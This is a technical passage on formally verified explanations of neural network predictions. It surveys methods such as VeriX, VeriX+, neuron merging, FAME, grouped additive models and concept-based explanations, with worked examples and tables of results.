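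In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva show that the deletion algorithm can compute such explanations with any verification tool that never reports a false adversarial example or misses a real one. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), explaining a prediction is then as hard as checking robustness, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the duality with contrastive sets also holds for these explanations.

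The restriction saves time because it fixes in advance whether many neurons are active. Suppose a neuron is active, with output x − 0.5, when that value is positive, and outputs 0 otherwise. The explained input has x = 0.75. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, the solver has to consider both cases. If x can move by only 0.05, it stays between 0.70 and 0.80, so the neuron is always active.

To apply this to the high-risk patient, we can rescale age and weight to run from 0 to 1 and leave blood type free. The patient's age becomes 0.75, which is 0.083 above its threshold, and the weight becomes 0.35, which is 0.05 above its threshold. Up to ε = 0.05, no feature has to be fixed. Between 0.05 and 0.083, fixing the weight is enough. Above 0.083, both age and weight have to be fixed.

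| ε | Explanation | Ages covered | Weights covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | empty set | 62.6–67.4 | 81–89 |
| 0.06 | {weight} | 61.4–68.6 | 85 |
| 0.10 | {age, weight} | 65 | 85 |

The explanation for ε = 0.06 leaves out age, although a 59-year-old of the same weight would be predicted low risk. That person is at a distance of 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't apply. {weight} is therefore an optimistic explanation if read as an ordinary sufficient set. The largest ε for which the empty set is an explanation gives the rescaled cube from the earlier section on how far approximations hold. Ecertify would look for this cube by sampling, but here a proof is used instead.

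With many features, the restriction greatly reduces coverage. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, each free pixel can take at most a tenth of its possible values. With ten free pixels, the guarantee covers at most one ten-billionth of the combinations that an unrestricted one would cover, and explanations of image networks leave hundreds of pixels free.

### VeriX and VeriX+

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) used a verification tool to run the deletion algorithm on image networks. For a handwritten 2, the explanation contained dark background pixels as well as the white stroke. They suggest that the network can rule out a 0 or a 3 only if certain areas are dark. If no change within ε alters the prediction, the explanation is empty, and they recommend a larger ε.

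The order of deletion affects the size of the explanation, as it does for other models. VeriX sets each pixel to zero or inverts it, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and tries to drop the least sensitive pixels first. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced this ranking in a successor, VeriX+, which computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only one pixel varies within ε. VeriX+ tries to drop the pixels with the highest bounds first, since changing them can lower the score least.

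VeriX+ also tests pixels in groups. It tries to free half of them with one check, and if that fails, it splits the half in two and tries again. With the same order of pixels, the result is the same as testing them one at a time. Testing in groups saves time when long runs of pixels are irrelevant, as in an image with a large irrelevant background, where one check can free hundreds of pixels. It would save no checks in a nine-feature example from the VeriX paper, where the explanation consists of the fourth, fifth and eighth features, because the runs of irrelevant features are short.

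VeriX+ also saves time by changing the order of its checks. A tool has to show, one class at a time, that none of the other classes can overtake the predicted one. VeriX+ starts with the class that has the second-highest score, so if a check is going to fail, it usually fails early. These changes made explanations 38% smaller on a dataset of German traffic signs (GTSRB) and cut computing time by 90% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Wu and colleagues also found that the size of an explanation helps detect wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data.

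Running several checks at once can also save time. According to *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), Izza, Huang and colleagues searched for several counterexamples in parallel in their 2024 work on distance-restricted explanations. Parallel checks can safely show which features to keep, but not which to free together. For the low-risk patient aged 40 who weighs 60, one can free either the age or the weight, but freeing both would include a 70-year-old who weighs 100.

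### Explaining a smaller network first

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up each check by merging neurons that behave alike near the input, which makes the network smaller. For each class, the merged network outputs a range that contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the fixed features are sufficient for the merged network, and therefore for the original.

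A failed check may only mean that merging neurons made the ranges too wide, so the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation. If not, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

In a simplified example with three features, a network predicts class 2. With the second and third features fixed, the merged network gives class 1 a score between 12 and 28 and class 2 a score between 31 and 59, so these two features are sufficient for the prediction. With only the third fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap and so do not prove that the third feature is sufficient by itself. Splitting some neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that it is.

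In the experiments, the merged network started with 10% of the neurons and grew in steps of 10 percentage points. The MNIST network had seven layers of 200 neurons. The networks for traffic signs and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, were convolutional. The table lists results for the original network first, then for the merging method. The sizes are the number of pixels left in the explanation when time ran out.

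| Dataset | ε | Average time to finish | Time limit | Size at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 0.01 | 208 / 122 s | 100 s | 409 / 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 0.001 | 1,838 / 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 / 308 |
| GTSRB (1,024 pixels) | 0.01 | 23,504 / 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 / 231 |

Even with merging, explaining the prediction for a traffic sign took almost three hours. The CIFAR-10 result also covers very little. Bassan and colleagues chose a smaller ε, 0.001, for that network because it was not very robust. An ordinary image file stores each colour as one of 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so the neighbourhood contains no other image that such a file could store.

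The choice of ε also strongly affects explanation size. In a separate test on MNIST, explanations averaged 59 pixels at ε = 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. The average time rose from 53 to 110 seconds. A small explanation may therefore only mean that the researchers chose a small neighbourhood.

The same experiments tested whether Anchors explanations are sufficient within these neighbourhoods. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. The counterexamples to the rest look almost identical to the explained image, so they are harder to dismiss than the impossible records in the tabular studies. They may be only a tiny share of the neighbourhood, in which case the explanations could still have high precision.

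The largest speed-up was on a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft. Its output is a number, so an explanation guarantees that the output stays within a tolerance. Bassan and colleagues' method averaged 36 seconds per explanation, compared with 8,815 seconds reported for VeriX. Some of that difference may come from the verification tool and hardware.

### Freeing many pixels with one calculation

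FAME mostly avoids using an exact solver. Instead, it uses a faster tool that gives a linear upper bound on how far each rival class's score could exceed the predicted class's score. Because the bound is linear, each pixel that is free to vary adds its own worst-case amount to it. FAME can free any group of pixels whose combined additions keep the bound for every rival class below zero.

Choosing the largest such group is a knapsack problem, which can take too long to solve exactly. FAME instead finds each pixel's largest share of any budget and starts with the pixel for which that share is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate this with three features and two rivals with budgets of 10 and 20.

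| Feature | Cost against rival 1 | Cost against rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME frees C first. It can then free A, which brings the total costs to 5 and 11. Also freeing B would raise the first total cost to 12, so B stays fixed in this round.

The bounds are loose when many pixels can vary at once, so FAME limits how many can vary, frees a group of pixels, and recomputes the bounds with that group free before looking for the next. It repeats this until it can't free any more, then tests the remaining pixels one at a time.

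FAME always returns a sufficient set, but the set may contain pixels that an exact method could free. FAME therefore runs a quick search for adversarial examples. If freeing one more pixel produces one, that pixel is necessary. Only pixels for which the search finds no adversarial example could be superfluous, so their number is an upper bound on how many an exact method could still free. VeriX+ can then check these pixels.

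Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs. The networks were small. The fully connected ones had two hidden layers of ten neurons, and the traffic-sign networks distinguished only ten types of sign. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and then the time in seconds.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | Upper bound on removable pixels | FAME, then VeriX+ |
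|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 / 13.9 | 225 / 8.8 | 44 | 224 / 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 / 56.7 | 122 / 5.6 | 104 | 114 / 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 / 56.2 | 333 / 5.3 | 12 | 333 / 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 / 185.0 | 322 / 7.4 | 220 | 322 / 138.1 |

The upper bound was very loose. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, it was 220 superfluous pixels, but VeriX+ found none. On all four networks, the exact check removed fewer than nine pixels on average. On three of them, FAME's explanations were smaller than those VeriX+ found alone, although only the VeriX+ explanations were guaranteed to be minimal. A minimal explanation can be larger than a slightly redundant one if its pixels were checked in a worse order.

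### The largest networks so far

Boumazouza and colleagues also explained the predictions of ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10. They describe their explanations as the first formal ones for such a complex architecture. With ε = 2/255, or two brightness levels, VeriX+ always ran out of time or memory. FAME finished on every image they processed, taking about 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

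The explanations were long because the complete procedure freed an average of only 241 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving about three quarters of the image fixed. The researchers also report an average of 476 free pixels before the last step. That step can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different sets of images.

ResNet-2B is the deepest image network among these examples, but the CIFAR-10 network that Bassan and colleagues explained has more weights, with 4.2 million in one layer compared with about 100,000 in ResNet-2B's largest layer. But they used an ε about an eighth as large as the one used for ResNet-2B.

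These methods have also explained small text classifiers. Bassan and colleagues explained one from the only language benchmark in an annual verification competition. The explanations had 6.7 features on average and took 0.7 seconds. The distance ε applied to the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the features are presumably those numbers rather than words. An earlier method that VeriX builds on explained sentiment classifiers and let each word change only to one of its closest neighbours. None of these experiments involves a large language model, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools are still limited for state-of-the-art networks.

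### Networks built to be easier to explain

Another approach is to choose a network whose structure makes proofs easier. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds the results. As with the linear classifiers discussed earlier, each feature's worst case is independent of the others, so the number of checks needed to find a smallest explanation grows only linearly. But a neural additive model can't represent a rule like "high risk if exactly one of two conditions holds", because the effect of each condition depends on the other.

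In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow components that combine several features. They prove that finding a smallest explanation can then be as hard as it is for an unrestricted network, even if each component uses only a small fixed number of features. The difficulty comes from features that several components share.

The first of their two ways around this is a stricter test, in which a shared free feature can take a different value in each component. Suppose that setting such a feature to 0 contributes −2 through one component and 3 through another, and setting it to 1 contributes 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the prediction stays positive, but the stricter test fails because it allows both components to contribute −2. Explanations that pass the test are always sufficient, but they can be longer than necessary.

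The other way is to restrict the model so that its features fall into small groups, with no interactions between groups. Each group's worst case is then independent of the others, and an integer programming solver can find an explanation with the fewest possible features. The table compares this with deleting features one at a time, on five of the nine tabular datasets tested. Each entry gives the average share of features in the explanation and the average time. For numerical features, ε was a tenth of a standard deviation.

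| Dataset | Features | Smallest explanation | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 15.7% / 50 s | 16.9% / 10 s |
| COMPAS | 13 | 19.7% / 40 s | 31.5% / 1,334 s |
| Adult | 14 | 19.5% / 867 s | 25.7% / 1,070 s |
| German Credit | 20 | 31.3% / 216 s | 66.3% / 3,064 s |
| HELOC (credit) | 22 | 21.1% / 710 s | 55.2% / 2,991 s |

Many of the slower runs on the two credit datasets probably hit a time limit before they finished, which would make their explanations longer than those the method would find with enough time. On the Adult data, under the stricter test, the new method and VeriX+ gave explanations of almost equal length. But the new method took a median of 18 seconds, compared with 332 for VeriX+, and finished 9,665 of 9,769 cases, compared with 7,562.

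Models this small can also be explained without a narrow ε. When Refaeli and colleagues let the numerical features of a heart disease dataset vary over their full range in the training data, the stricter method still explained the predictions for 60 of 61 patients. The average explanation grew from 3.8 to 8.0 of the 13 features, and the average time rose from 131 to 303 seconds.

Models built to be explained exactly are less flexible, though the loss of accuracy can be small. On California Housing, a purely additive model was 86.2% accurate, one with small groups of features 87.8%, and one with every pair of features 88.9%. The researchers also trained ordinary networks on two medical datasets and built grouped models from the interactions they detected in those networks. The grouped models were 2.6 and 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks, but the test sets were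 so small that these differences amount to four and two patients, respectively. Computing explanations soon becomes impractical as interactions grow more complex. On a bicycle rental dataset, only 32% of the explanations finished within an hour when components included up to four features.

### Concepts instead of pixels

An explanation made up of 300 separate pixels is hard to read, even if it is proved correct. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead uses concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" as the features. A set of concepts is sufficient if erasing any combination of the other concepts from the network's internal representation of the image leaves the prediction unchanged. "Harbour" was sufficient for some images that a network correctly labelled as ships, and "forest" was sufficient for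 some images of deer. Such results can show that a network relies on the background.

This approach can handle much larger networks, including ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It can also show what many predictions have in common. Canizales and colleagues count how often each explanation recurs among images that the network treats alike, and report that a few short explanations account for most of the images.

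The explanation's fidelity now depends on the translation into concepts as well as on the network. To represent a concept, the method runs captions about it through CLIP, then uses a fitted linear map to connect CLIP's representation with that of the explained network. If the map is inaccurate or a concept is missing, the explanation may fit the translation better than it fits the network.

The explanations also depend on how concepts are erased. With the same search algorithm, for car images that ResNet18 had classified correctly, one erasure method gave an average of 42 sufficient sets per image, another gave 32, and a third gave none within the search limits. On VGG19, one method often changed the prediction even when it had nothing to erase, so Canizales and colleagues dropped it for that network.

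Their check also assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. They need this assumption because testing every combination of erased concepts is impossible with a vocabulary of 300. If it is true, they only need to erase all the concepts outside the set at once and run the last part of the network a single time. They give experimental evidence for the assumption but do not prove that it holds for these networks. If it fails for some combination, a set that passes the check can be an optimistic explanation.
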